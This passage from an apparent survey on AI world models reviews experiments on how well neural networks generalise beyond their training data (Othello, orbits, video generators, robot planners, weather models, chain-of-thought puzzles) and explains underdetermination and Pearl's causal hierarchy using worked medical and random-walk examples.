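Vafa and colleagues applied a more general version of this test to five network designs, including transformers. In one case, they trained the networks on sequences of moves (left, right or stay) along a line of up to five positions. This resembles the walk on a ring in the previous section, but the data record only the moves, so the network must infer the position. The top prediction of every design was always a legal move.

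The researchers then randomly labelled each position 0 or 1, fine-tuned the network on 100 examples, and checked its predictions for other sequences. They repeated this 100 times with new labels. A network that organises its knowledge by position should give the same label to any two sequences that end in the same place, and should treat sequences that end in different places independently. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, the transformer trained on five positions scored 0.48 for the first property and 0.68 for the second. An LSTM, an older design that updates a running memory at each step, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

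In Othello, prior training barely changed the transformer's score for treating identical boards alike (0.71 without it, 0.70 with it). Its score for telling different boards apart fell from 0.84 without prior training to 0.62 with it. This appears to be partly because the networks tend to group together boards with the same legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often got some squares wrong but produced a board with exactly the right legal moves, which was all the original training task required.

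Another result in the same paper suggests the opposite. Prior training on Othello raised the transformer's accuracy from 75% to 96% when it predicted which colour had more discs, and it also helped on two other questions about the board. Labelling each board by a coin toss produces an arbitrary function, so a network may have plenty of information about the discs and still generalise badly from 100 such labels. The coin-toss test is therefore better evidence of what a network can easily learn next than of all the information it contains.

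### Whether the results carry over to large language models

The most common reply to these experiments is that they are weak evidence about large language models. A network trained only on orbits does not need to develop a concept of force. But a model trained on the web also learns from physics textbooks, engineering problems and computer simulations, where the same law is useful in many ways, and learning it once may be easier than learning a separate trick for each. Zhu similarly argues that text describes so many actions and their consequences that next-token prediction may produce implicit representations of the world. Vafa and colleagues themselves cite experiments in which large language models inferred a hidden fact from hints scattered across their training documents and then used it.

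To test the effect of larger models, *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the Othello experiment with seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on about 132,000 championship games and 23.8 million synthetic ones. It concludes that these models also learn the structure of the game and do more than memorise patterns. This is evidence that the original finding was not peculiar to one small network. But the training games were as narrow as before, so the result does not show what broader data would add.

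Evidence on models with broad training is less favourable, though most of it is old. In the 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues gave eight language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4, released in 2023, solved every puzzle in which the clues fixed the whole arrangement. The researchers also gave GPT-4 pairs of different clues that left the same arrangements possible, and asked which further statements could be true. Its answers were consistent for only 21% of the pairs. The best of the eight models, a version of Qwen 1.5, was consistent for 53%.

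The 2025 study included a small test of three reasoning models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet around a star, with the force given at 10 of them, and had to fill in the rest. The prompt said the numbers came from a planet orbiting the sun but did not say they were forces. The task can be solved by hand. In the researchers' sample prompt, the star is at the origin and one labelled point, at (−26.06, −7.01), has a value of 2.908 × 10⁻⁵. Multiplying this value by the squared distance from the star gives 0.0212, and the next labelled point gives the same result. Dividing 0.0212 by the squared distance at any other point gives the missing value there.

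Most of the models' predictions were poor, and symbolic regression did not recover Newton's law from any of them. All three models can state the law when asked, so the result suggests that being able to state a law does not ensure that a model will apply it to unlabelled numbers. The evidence is limited, however, because the test covered only five solar systems and each model had to write out hundreds of values in one answer. The researchers could not run the full fine-tuning test because the models are proprietary and the cost would have been high.

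Sendhil Mullainathan, a co-author of both studies, still held in 2026 that models cannot infer general world models from sparse data. His view is reported in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article on whether AI could make a discovery like Einstein's. The article dates the orbit experiment to July 2026, but the paper is from July 2025. It also reports that in May 2026 an AI system refuted an 80-year-old conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Mullainathan called this a real conceptual advance because the system had introduced some new, small-scale abstractions, though it built on ideas already in the mathematical literature.

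## Interpolation, recombination and extrapolation: video, robots, weather and reasoning steps

The orbit network in the previous section made accurate forecasts for new solar systems, but those systems all resembled the ones it had trained on. New cases can differ from the training data in three ways, and models handle some of these differences much better than others.

Suppose a model learns from videos of solid steel balls rolling across a table. The balls are 2 to 6 cm wide and roll at 1 to 4 metres per second, but those wider than 4 cm never go faster than 2 metres per second. A 3.1 cm ball at 2.7 metres per second may not appear in the videos, but it lies among cases that do, so predicting its path is interpolation. A 5 cm ball at 3.5 metres per second combines a size and a speed that each appear in the videos, but never together. Predicting its path is recombination, which researchers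 usually call compositional or combinatorial generalisation. Any ball at 6 metres per second is faster than all the balls in the videos, so predicting its path is extrapolation.

Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, a study of predictive models for robots, put these distinctions into symbols. They describe a situation by a list of factors, such as the position of a block or the angle of a gripper, together with the action taken. The support of a factor is the set of values it takes somewhere in training. The combinatorial space contains every possible combination of those values:

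$$\mathcal{C}^{\times} = \mathcal{Z}_1 \times \mathcal{Z}_2 \times \dots \times \mathcal{Z}_K \times \mathcal{A}$$

Here $\mathcal{Z}_k$ is the support of the $k$-th factor and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions in the data. For the steel balls, this space is a rectangle with sides for width and speed. The videos cover an L-shaped two thirds of it. Interpolation is inside the L, recombination is in the missing corner, and extrapolation is outside the rectangle.

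These labels depend on how a researcher describes the case. A ball's energy grows with the cube of its width and the square of its speed, so the 5 cm ball at 3.5 metres per second has about 1.5 times as much energy as the most energetic ball in the videos. A researcher who recorded size and speed would call it a new combination, while one who recorded energy would call it extrapolation. Some researchers hold that when data has as many factors as an image does, almost every new case lies outside its range.

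### Speeds and storms outside the range

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2025) tested all three cases on video generators in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*. When they first released the study in November 2024, many developers hoped that larger models and more video would be enough for a generator to learn the laws of physics. The researchers built a simulator that draws untextured two-dimensional shapes moving according to laws such as inertia and the conservation of energy. It could produce as much training video as they wanted, and they knew its rules exactly.

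The generators predicted perfectly within the range of the training data. Their predictions on new combinations improved as the researchers scaled up. The generators failed outside the training range, and Kang and colleagues concluded that scaling alone would not be enough for such models to learn the underlying laws.

Further experiments suggested a reason. In new cases, the models tended to copy the motion in the closest training example. Which example counted as closest depended most on colour, then on size, velocity and shape, in that order. This ordering implies that a model trained only on fast red balls and slow blue ones would tend to make a fast blue ball slow down. Copying works well only when the training data contain a close match.

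A similar question matters for public safety in weather forecasting, where a "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the historical record contains no example. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) created such events by deleting storms from the record. They trained some versions of FourCastNet, an AI weather model, on all global weather data from 1979 to 2015, and others on the same data without tropical cyclones of Category 3 or above anywhere in the world. They then tested them all on Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

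Category 3 begins at sustained winds of 178 km/h and Category 5 at 252 km/h, so the test storms had winds at least 40% faster than any storm left in the reduced data. The model trained without strong storms could not forecast them accurately, but its forecasts of global weather were about as good as those of the other versions. Intense cyclones cover a small part of the globe on a few days of the year, so a complete failure to predict them barely changes a worldwide average.

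In principle, traditional weather programs don't have this difficulty, because their equations apply to weak and strong storms alike. FourCastNet could have learned the same relations from the many weaker storms it trained on, but what it learned did not carry over to stronger ones.

### Familiar parts in new combinations

Sun and colleagues also trained versions with strong cyclones removed from only one region, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. The training data still included strong cyclones elsewhere and other weather in that region. These versions showed promise in forecasting the missing storms, so the model could apply some of what it had learned about intense cyclones in one ocean to another. This result also makes it less likely that the version trained without any strong storms failed merely because it had less data.

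In robotics, recombination matters because of the way engineers collect data. A robot's world model predicts how a scene will change after a given action, which lets a planning program try out actions in the model before the robot moves. Engineers usually train these models on recordings of experts completing a task. Nam and colleagues point out that this can leave the effect of the action undetermined. If the expert always takes the action $\pi(s)$ in situation $s$, a model can reach zero training error with

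$$\hat{T}(s,a) = T(s,\pi(s))$$

where $T$ gives the true next situation. This model ignores the action $a$ it receives and always predicts the result of what the expert would have done. It fits the recordings perfectly and is useless for planning, because a planner has to compare actions that the expert did not take.

Nam and colleagues looked for this problem by creating eight new tasks in the environments of four common ones, keeping the physical rules and changing the goals. In one of the original tasks, Push-T, an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a marked position. In the new task Avoid-T, the agent must reach a corner without touching the block. In Stack-T, it must push the block onto the target with the opposite rotation, and in Push-T Anti-goal, it must push the block away from the target. They confirmed statistically that each factor stayed within the values seen in training, while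 the combinations were rare in the expert data.

The researchers trained every model only on expert recordings of the original task. For both the old and the new goals, a planner then used each model to choose the action sequences whose predicted outcome came closest to the goal. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded. The first three models learn from images. The last one receives the true positions and angles, so it doesn't have to infer them from images.

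| Model | Push-T (training task) | Avoid-T | Stack-T | Push-T Anti-goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 84.7 | 27.3 | 46.0 | 56.7 |
| Sensorimotor World Model | 84.7 | 85.3 | 32.0 | 50.7 |
| DINO-WM | 74.0 | 11.3 | 40.7 | 42.0 |
| True-state predictor | 92.7 | 100.0 | 70.7 | 81.3 |

LeWorldModel's drop in performance on Avoid-T is striking because the task needs only movement across a flat surface, and the Push-T recordings contain plenty of that. But in those recordings, an agent far from the block nearly always moves towards it. The Sensorimotor model's performance did not drop on Avoid-T. It is also trained to infer the action between successive scenes, which may have kept it from ignoring actions. The true-state predictor performed perfectly on Avoid-T, so much of the image-based models' difficulty came from how they represented the scene.

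To test directly whether the model ignores actions, Nam and colleagues kept a scene fixed, substituted other actions, and measured how much the model's internal prediction changed. It changed least when the goal left the expert little choice. They caution that low sensitivity does not by itself make a prediction wrong, but the result fits the pattern expected from the equation above.

Even with true positions, the models did worse on goals that required contact with an object. The true-state predictor's short-range error was 476 times as large on Stack-T as on Push-T, but this ratio overstates the practical harm because the error on Push-T was almost zero. Planning success, a better measure of the harm, fell from 92.7% to 70.7%. Success fell further, from 74.0% to 16.7%, when a robot arm that had learned to insert a peg into a slot had to pull it out.

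Nam and colleagues give a condition under which recombination should be easy. Suppose that the next value of each factor depends on only a few of the others, and that training covers every combination of those few. The situation as a whole can then be new while every small calculation inside it is familiar. If $\epsilon_k$ is the largest error the model makes on factor $k$ for inputs covered in training, its total error on the new situation is at most

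$$\sqrt{\epsilon_1^2 + \epsilon_2^2 + \dots + \epsilon_K^2}$$

An agent moving through open space meets this condition because its next position depends on where it is and which way it moves, not on where the block is. So does the walker on the ring in an earlier section, whose next position depends only on its present one. The condition fails when a gripper touches a block, because the result depends on the exact position, angle and direction of the contact. One of the eight tasks requires the robot to hold a cube by opposite edges, a grip that does not appear in the expert recordings. Each factor is familiar but the contact is new, so this case is arguably closer to extrapolation.

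The condition also assumes that training has already found the correct small calculations, and Nam and colleagues do not claim that expert recordings are enough to find them.

### Reasoning steps in an artificial language

Many language models write out intermediate steps before giving an answer, a technique called chain-of-thought. This technique might help with recombination, because a model that performs one familiar step at a time could in principle handle any sequence of those steps. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, tested this with puzzles they invented, so that they knew everything the models had trained on.

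The puzzles transform strings of letters using two main operations. One replaces every letter with the letter 13 places further along the alphabet, turning APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, turning APPLE into PPLEA. A two-step puzzle applies two operations in a row, and the model has to write the intermediate string as well as the answer. The researchers trained models from scratch on some sequences of operations and tested them on others.

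| Operations in training | Operations in the test | Completely correct |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in the test | Same as in training | 100% |
| Three of the four possible pairs | The fourth pair | 0.01% |
| One operation, applied twice | That operation, then an unseen one | 0% |
| One operation, applied twice | An unseen operation, applied twice | 0% |

In the second row, the models had seen both operations in training but not their combination. They wrote the intermediate string correctly every time but then nearly always gave the wrong answer, because they followed the most similar sequence from training. For example, a model that had never replaced letters twice in a row would turn APPLE into NCCYR and then move the first letter to the end instead of replacing the letters again. Models also made the opposite error. The two operations give the same result in either order, so models trained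 on one order and tested on the other always reached the right answer, but through the wrong intermediate string.

These results show that writing out steps does not guarantee that a model can combine them freely. The test is also very demanding, because with only two operations and three pairs in training, a network that memorises three procedures fits the data as well as one that learns a general procedure for applying any operation after any other.

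Zhao and colleagues varied length separately. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three and five letters, often adding or dropping letters to get back to four. Models also did well on puzzles with as many steps as those in their training data, and failed when the data contained no puzzles with that many steps. To test format, the researchers inserted, deleted or replaced tokens in the question. Insertions hurt performance most, and changes to the letters or the names of the operations mattered more than changes to the surrounding words.

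The researchers explain these failures by the distance between training and test data, and support the explanation with a theorem:

$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + 2B\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

$R_{\text{test}}$ is the expected loss on the test distribution, $\hat{R}_{\text{train}}$ is the average loss on $n$ training examples, and $B$ is the largest possible loss. $\Delta$ measures the difference between the two distributions, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they do not overlap. According to the theorem, the inequality holds with probability $1-\delta$.

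The theorem limits how badly a model can do when the distributions are close, but it does not predict failure when they are far apart. For a pair of operations that never occurred in training, $\Delta$ is 1 and the right-hand side is at least $2B$, twice the largest loss that any model could have, so the bound holds for every model, good or bad. On the ring, walks that start at position 7 are all different from walks that start at position 0, so $\Delta$ is also 1, but the simple counting program handles them correctly. Success on a new case depends on whether the model breaks it into parts that it already knows, and $\Delta$ does not measure that.

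### Diversity and quantity of data

If models rely on familiar parts, the variety of the data should matter more than its amount. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Context and Diversity Matter*, measured the two separately by training a world model on computer-generated mazes to predict the next image an agent would see as it moved. The two main training sets each contained 320 million frames, from 32,000 walks of 10,000 frames. One set's walks came from 32,000 different mazes, and the other's from only 128.

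The model could also learn about a maze while walking through it, with no change to its parameters, by using the context, meaning the frames it had already received. The researchers scored each predicted image by its similarity to the real one in decibels, where higher is better.

| Training mazes | Unseen maze, 1 frame | Unseen maze, 10,000 frames | Training maze, 10,000 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
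| 128 | 17.5 | 21.5 | 26.0 |
| 32,000 | 16.4 | 24.7 | 25.1 |

After 10,000 frames in an unseen maze, the model with more varied training had roughly half the squared error of the other. But its predictions were slightly worse in mazes from its training set and at the start of a new maze. Training on many different mazes was not enough by itself. When the researchers cut the 320 million frames into walks of only 100 frames, the model trained on 32,000 mazes scored just 20.3 after a long walk in a new maze.

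Wang and colleagues explain the difference by how a model uses context. It may recognise which training environment is most similar to the new one and predict as if it were in that environment, but its error then cannot fall below the mismatch between the two. Or it may learn from the context how the new environment behaves, and then its error keeps shrinking as the context grows. Recognising a similar environment is close to the copying that Kang and colleagues found in video generators.

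A second experiment used simulated carts that balance a pole, with varying gravity, masses and pole lengths. Models trained on one or four systems did well only on the systems they had seen. A model trained on 16 systems drawn from a wide range of settings did about as well as one trained on 8,000 drawn from a narrow range, and a model trained on 8,000 from the wide range clearly beat both. Each model trained on roughly the same amount of data, so both the number of systems and the range they covered mattered. The model trained on four systems generalised better early in training than at the end.

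The other experiments fit this account. Scaling up did not help Kang's video generators outside the range of their training videos, and FourCastNet failed on the strongest cyclones when only the stronger ones were removed from its training data. Zhao and colleagues' models failed on operations missing from their training data, but quickly learned them when about one fine-tuning example in 6,700 included them. They needed fewer such examples when the new operations resembled the old ones.

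Training a robot video model on failures as well as successes can make its predictions more accurate. *World-VLA-Loop* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) started with Cosmos-Predict 2, a large video model already trained on a lot of robot-related footage. The model often showed a robot grasping an object when the actions it received would have narrowly missed. Most robot recordings show successful attempts, so its training data contained little evidence of what happens after a near miss. The researchers fine-tuned it on roughly 50 successes and 50 near misses for each task. Its videos then showed the correct outcome in 90% to 92% of cases on the three tasks they compared. Without the near misses, the figure was 54% to 66%, not much better than chance. Leaving them out also removed about half of the fine-tuning data, so some of the difference may be due to quantity rather than variety.

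Nam and colleagues doubt that data alone can solve the problem, because no dataset can cover every combination of situation and action, and engineers often can't tell which combinations are missing. Zidan and colleagues consider it an open question whether a model can learn how an environment behaves just by watching video, or must also act in it and observe the results.

### Whether larger models behave the same way

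Most of the models in these experiments are small or have narrow training data. A commercial video generator was trained on videos of balls of many sizes at many speeds, so a case that was extrapolation for Kang's models may be interpolation for it. Failures in small models are therefore weak evidence of which tasks a large model will fail at, but better evidence of what may happen when a large model does reach a case unlike its training data, if it learns in a similar way.

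Video generators have improved. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) reports that Veo 3, Google's video model, can show a basketball bouncing down a staircase with plausible gravity, momentum and deformation on impact. But bouncing balls are common in video, so the clip could come from familiar examples or from a learned law. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) similarly notes that when a generated apple falls, the model may represent the forces in the scene or may simply be following a prompt that asked for a falling apple. Zidan and colleagues conclude that current generators capture regularities that accompany physical behaviour but do not enforce physical laws. As recently as February 2025, *WorldModelBench* based its five tests of physical accuracy partly on common failures, such as objects that float or pass through each other.

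The near misses in Liu's experiment are stronger evidence that the problem persists in larger models, since Cosmos-Predict 2 had broad training and still tended to show them as successes. DINO-WM also suggests this, because it uses an image encoder from large-scale pretraining and still failed in most attempts at Avoid-T, although it learned to predict movement only from the Push-T recordings. Broad pretraining does seem to make the problem easier to fix, as Liu and colleagues needed only about 100 recordings per task.

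For language, Zhao and colleagues trained models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters and found the same pattern at every size. They also fine-tuned two pretrained language models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on their puzzles and saw similar trends. This is some evidence that the results carry over to pretrained models, but it mainly concerns how a model generalises from narrow fine-tuning, not what it can do with its earlier training. They acknowledge that their puzzles lack the richness of ordinary language and that only a commercial model's developers can measure how far a question lies from its training data.

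Weather offers a better comparison because the large systems already make real forecasts. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (October 2026) compared three leading AI models on 178 tropical cyclones. The two operational AI models improved on the European weather centre's physics-based ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions, and their relative advantage was larger near cyclones than over the whole globe. This counts against any general claim that AI models fail on dangerous weather. But the models trained on a record that includes strong cyclones, so the result does not show that they could forecast storms beyond that record.

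AI models have done less well on rare weather events. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) tested Pangu-Weather, a Chinese AI model, on storms from 2020 to 2024. It predicted tracks better than physics-based models overall, but worse for storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) cites a study by Zhang and colleagues that found physics-based models predicted record-breaking weather better than AI models. It also cites later work by Sun and colleagues on the unprecedented rain in Dubai in 2024, which they approach through "translocation", where a model applies what it has learned about extreme weather in one region to another.

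## Why fitting the data does not settle counterfactual questions

Many of the failures in the previous section happened because more than one rule fitted the training data and the model learned one that was wrong for the new case. Janus raised this possibility in "Simulators". If the training data cover only some of the possible conditions, many different "laws of physics" may predict the data equally well but give different predictions for the rest. This problem, called underdetermination, matters most for counterfactual questions, because counterfactual events are by definition missing from the record.

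### How selection changes the learned rule

The ring walker from earlier moves around twelve positions, stepping forward by 1 or 5 with equal probability. Suppose someone deletes every training walk that touches position 9. This leaves 1,727,638 of the 12,582,912 possible 20-step walks, or about 14%. In these walks, the walker always moves by 5 from position 8 and by 1 from position 4, because the other move would land on 9. A program that fits the remaining walks perfectly gives those moves a probability of 1. These walks contain no information about moves from position 9.

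The deletion also affects positions further away. A walker at position 7 has four equally likely pairs of next moves: to 8 and then 9, to 8 and then 1, to 0 and then 1, or to 0 and then 5. The deletion removes the first pair, and only one of the other three passes through 8. So in the remaining walks, the walker goes from 7 to 8 a third of the time, although the true probability is one half. The last step of a walk is an exception. The deletion distorts the apparent probabilities at eight of the eleven positions the walks still visit.

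Testing on held-out walks doesn't reveal the problem if they were selected in the same way as the training walks. The walker's true rule has a loss of 16.35 on each of these walks, while the distorted rule that best fits them has a loss of 14.36. The distorted rule scores better on the test because it describes the selected walks more accurately.

A different walker could also have produced the same collection without anyone deleting walks, if its own rule used exactly the distorted odds and so never took it to position 9. If someone places each walker at position 8, the first moves to 9 half the time and the second never does. Which walker produced the collection cannot be determined from any number of its walks.

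A program's prediction for position 9 then depends on its inductive bias. A program that keeps separate counts for each position has no estimate. One that assumes neighbouring positions behave alike would average positions 8 and 10 and give the move of 1 a probability of about 0.3. One that assumes the same odds everywhere would estimate one half, which is correct. This last program fits the training walks worse than the first, but its estimate is right because its assumption happens to be true of this walker. If position 9 contained a trap, its estimate would be wrong.

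Real training data are selected in similar ways, like the shortest taxi routes and the expert robot recordings in earlier sections. Newspapers add another kind of selection because they mostly report unusual events.

### Observing, intervening and asking what would have happened

A walker that someone puts at a position may not do what walkers usually do there. The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguished three levels of questions. Observational questions are about what to expect after seeing something, interventional questions are about what would happen if someone changed something, and counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different.

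*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which questions at the three levels have very different answers. A quarter of the people with a disease have a natural resistance to it. A drug saves everyone with resistance and kills everyone without it. Doctors don't know who is resistant, but they usually prescribe the drug to patients with hypertension, a symptom that only resistant patients have. The table applies the paper's probabilities to 10,000 patients.

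| Patients | Number | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Resistant, took the drug | 2,150 | 2,150 |
| Resistant, did not take it | 350 | 245 |
| Not resistant, took the drug | 750 | 0 |
| Not resistant, did not take it | 6,750 | 2,025 |

The observational question is how many of the patients who took the drug survived. Of the 2,900 who took it, 2,150 (74%) survived, compared with 32% of those who did not take it. Someone with only these records might conclude that the drug works.

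The interventional question is how many patients would survive if an official gave the drug to everyone. All 2,500 resistant patients would live and the other 7,500 would die, so 25% would survive. If the official withheld the drug from everyone, 40% would survive. The drug is harmful on average, but it looks beneficial in the records because doctors mostly gave it to the people it helps.

The counterfactual question is what fraction of the 4,830 patients who died without the drug would have lived if they had taken it. Only the 105 resistant patients among them would have lived, or about 2%.

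Bareinboim and colleagues prove in their Causal Hierarchy Theorem that, for almost any system, complete information at one level leaves some questions at the next level unanswered. "Almost any" means that if someone drew a system at random from any smooth distribution over possible systems, the probability of drawing an exception would be zero. More data of the same kind or more computing power does not help, because such data does not contain the missing information.

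A second example from the same work shows how two systems can produce identical records. In the first, patients take a drug at random, and it does nothing. In the second, there are four equally common kinds of patient:

- Some take the drug and recover.
- Some take it and die.
- Some refuse it and recover anyway.
- Some refuse it and die, but would have recovered if they had taken it.

In both systems, each combination of treatment and outcome appears in a quarter of the records. Giving everyone the drug would leave recovery at one half in the first system but raise it to three quarters in the second. The difference comes entirely from how the fourth kind of patient would respond to the drug. These patients never take it, just as the selected walks never visit position 9.

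An experiment would distinguish these two systems, but it wouldn't answer every counterfactual question. Suppose that in a randomised trial of a drug, half the patients in each group recover and the rest die. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure everyone who would have died and kill everyone who would have recovered. In the first case, a patient who took the drug and died would have died without it too. In the second, that patient would have recovered without it. As *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) points out, nobody can re-run the experiment on the same patients to see how they would have fared without the drug.

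The theorem doesn't make it impossible to learn about causes from observation. It means that some knowledge of causes has to come from outside the data. In the example with resistant patients, an analyst could calculate the effect of giving everyone the drug if the records included hypertension. All the treated patients with hypertension survived, as did 1.6% of the treated patients without it, and 23.75% of the population has hypertension. Weighting the two survival rates by the size of each group gives

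$$0.2375 \times 1 + 0.7625 \times 0.0164 = 0.25$$

which is the right answer. But the calculation is valid only if hypertension is the sole reason that resistant patients receive the drug more often, and the records alone cannot confirm this.

*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) considers models that agree on everything observed so far but differ under intervention, and measures how much additional information is needed to tell them apart.

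The theorem is less restrictive for language models than it first appears, because their training text includes reports of randomised trials, accounts of policy changes and textbooks that explain mechanisms. A trial report is an observation in the training data, but it records an intervention in the world. The theorem is a serious obstacle when the corpus contains neither relevant experiments nor a description of the mechanism.

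### Learning a whole system from one part of it

The results on drugs concern a few variables that are either present or absent. In *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024) instead studied systems that change continuously over time, such as pendulums, neurons and the climate. A model trained on part of such a system's behaviour may or may not be right about the rest.

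One of Göring and colleagues' test systems, the Duffing oscillator, behaves like a ball rolling with friction in a landscape with two valleys. The ball's starting position and velocity determine which valley it settles in. A basin of attraction is the set of starting conditions that lead to the same final behaviour. They trained models on trajectories from one basin and tested them on trajectories from the other.

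They proved two contrasting theorems. The first concerns methods such as SINDy, which builds an equation by choosing a few terms from a list that the researcher supplies. If the list contains the right terms, one trajectory from one basin is generally enough to determine the behaviour everywhere. The exception is a trajectory whose points all satisfy an equation made of terms on the list. For example, if the ball's path is the circle $x^2 + y^2 = 1$, then $x^2 + y^2 - 1$ is zero along the path, so adding any multiple of it to the learned rule changes nothing on the circle but changes the predictions everywhere else.

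The second theorem concerns flexible models, such as neural networks, when nothing is assumed about the form of the rule. For systems with more than one basin, and under a mild technical condition, there are infinitely many rules for which

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{train}} = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \mathcal{E}_{\text{test}} \ge \varepsilon$$

where the two errors measure how far the model's long-term behaviour is from the true one in the basins it trained on and in the others, and $\varepsilon$ is some fixed positive number. This holds for every choice of training loss. More data from the same basin does not help either, because all these rules already fit that basin perfectly.

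The experiments agreed with the theorems. Göring and colleagues trained three widely used kinds of model 50 times each on one basin of the Duffing oscillator. The models reproduced that basin and failed on the other. They could represent both basins, since they learned them almost perfectly when the training data included both. SINDy succeeded on both basins when its list of candidate terms included the cubic term from the true equation. Without that term, its equation was at best correct near the training data.

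Göring and colleagues traced the failures partly to inductive bias. With the usual starting settings, a recurrent neural network begins training as a system with a single resting point, so it is already biased towards solutions with one basin. Settings that produce richer behaviour at the start make the network almost impossible to train. The researchers also took networks that had learned both basins and continued training them on data from only one. The error on the other basin rose about twentyfold, while the error on the basin used for training barely changed. Ordinary training therefore erased a correct rule that still fitted the data. The preference for simple solutions, which deep learning researchers often expect to help with generalisation, favoured the wrong rule here.

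*Learning Beyond Experience* (2025) reports a more encouraging result with reservoir computers, which are large networks with fixed random connections whose training adjusts only the output layer. After training on trajectories from a single basin, they recovered the behaviour of other basins, including some with intricate, fractal-like boundaries. This is compatible with the second theorem, which states only that some perfect fits go wrong outside the training basin. To predict unseen basins correctly, a model needs an inductive bias that suits the system, and the reservoir computers evidently had one for these systems.

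*Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (Trede, Doll and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same laboratory as Göring's work, studied models trained on many related systems at once. These models often learn the parameter that distinguishes one system from another, but still fail to predict what happens past a tipping point, where the behaviour changes in kind. Trede and colleagues found that the structure built into the models did not match typical properties of physical systems. Correcting three such mismatches gave the models better assumptions about the systems, which let them predict behaviour beyond tipping points without any data from there.

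### What success after a change implies

If a model keeps working when its environment changes, that is evidence about what it has learned. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that any agent that keeps making good decisions under a large enough set of changes must have learned a causal model of its environment, one that predicts the results of interventions. This holds regardless of how the agent was built or trained.

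The proof is a procedure for extracting the causal model from the agent's decisions. In the example of the resistant patients, suppose a forecaster earns a point for each correct prediction of whether a patient will live. The forecaster is told that everyone will receive the drug and that each patient also has a probability $p$ of receiving a treatment that always works. The chance of survival is then $p + (1-p)q$, where $q$ is the chance of survival when everyone gets the drug alone. A perfect forecaster predicts death when $p$ is low and switches to predicting survival when the total passes one half. If the switch comes at $p = 1/3$, then $q$ must be 1/4, which we can work out without asking the forecaster about the drug directly. Repeating this with other combinations of changes reveals the rest of the causal model.

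When the agent's choices are good but not perfect, the procedure recovers an approximate model. As long as the agent's shortfall is small, the model's errors grow in proportion to it. Weak causal links may go undetected. Richens and Everitt used simulations of 1,000 randomly generated environments to test how the error grows.

The theorem rests on strong assumptions:

- The agent must do well under every combination of a wide class of changes to all the relevant variables in its environment, including variables that it cannot observe.
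- Its decisions must not affect the environment. Forecasting a patient's survival satisfies this, but playing a game does not.
- The best decision must depend on the state of the environment, since otherwise an agent could do well without knowing anything.
- The proof supposes that someone tells the agent what has changed. This makes the result stronger, because coping with unannounced changes is harder and requires at least as much knowledge.

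There are also exceptions for finely balanced environments, as in the Causal Hierarchy Theorem. Richens and Everitt add that some changes, such as selection bias, are not naturally interventions. Deleting walks that visit position 9, for instance, changes the data but not how the walker moves.

Two later papers relax some of these conditions. *General agents contain world models* (2025) allows the agent's actions to affect the environment, and shows that an agent able to reach a sufficiently varied set of goals, each with several steps, must contain a model that predicts the effects of its actions. The proof assumes that the agent can observe the full state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that observe only part of the state and agents that act partly at random. It also requires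 less of the agent, because the proof needs only goals that combine two different subgoals.

These theorems assume an agent that already succeeds, and they do not imply that training on prediction will produce one. Richens and Everitt stress that no agent can learn a causal model that its training data do not determine. They interpret the Othello network of Li and colleagues, which found legal moves on boards that no game can produce, as having learned something much like a causal model. The orbit network of Vafa and colleagues had no comparable success, so the theorems give no reason to think it learned a causal model.

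### Prompts as evidence

A user who wants a language model to answer a counterfactual question usually describes the imagined situation in a prompt. The prompt does not make the situation true, even inside the model. It is evidence about which text the model is continuing. For a model that predicts its training distribution perfectly, the probability of each possible source follows Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{source} \mid \text{prompt}) \propto P(\text{prompt} \mid \text{source}) \times P(\text{source})$$

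A source can be a kind of author, a kind of document or a set of circumstances. The last factor is the source's share of the training distribution. The collection that mixed walks from two walkers followed this rule, so the best prediction after three moves of 1 changed when one walker contributed fewer walks.

Suppose a model trains only on the hospital records in the table above, written as sentences. After "The patient took the drug. The patient", the correct probability that the text goes on to report survival is 74%. A health official who plans to give the drug to everyone then types the same words to find out what will happen to a typical patient. The model again gives 74%, but only 25% of patients would survive if everyone took the drug. In the records, a doctor had chosen to prescribe the drug, which was a sign that the patient was probably resistant. The official's plan to treat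 everyone is not a sign of resistance. The model predicts the records correctly, but the official has used an observational answer for an interventional question.

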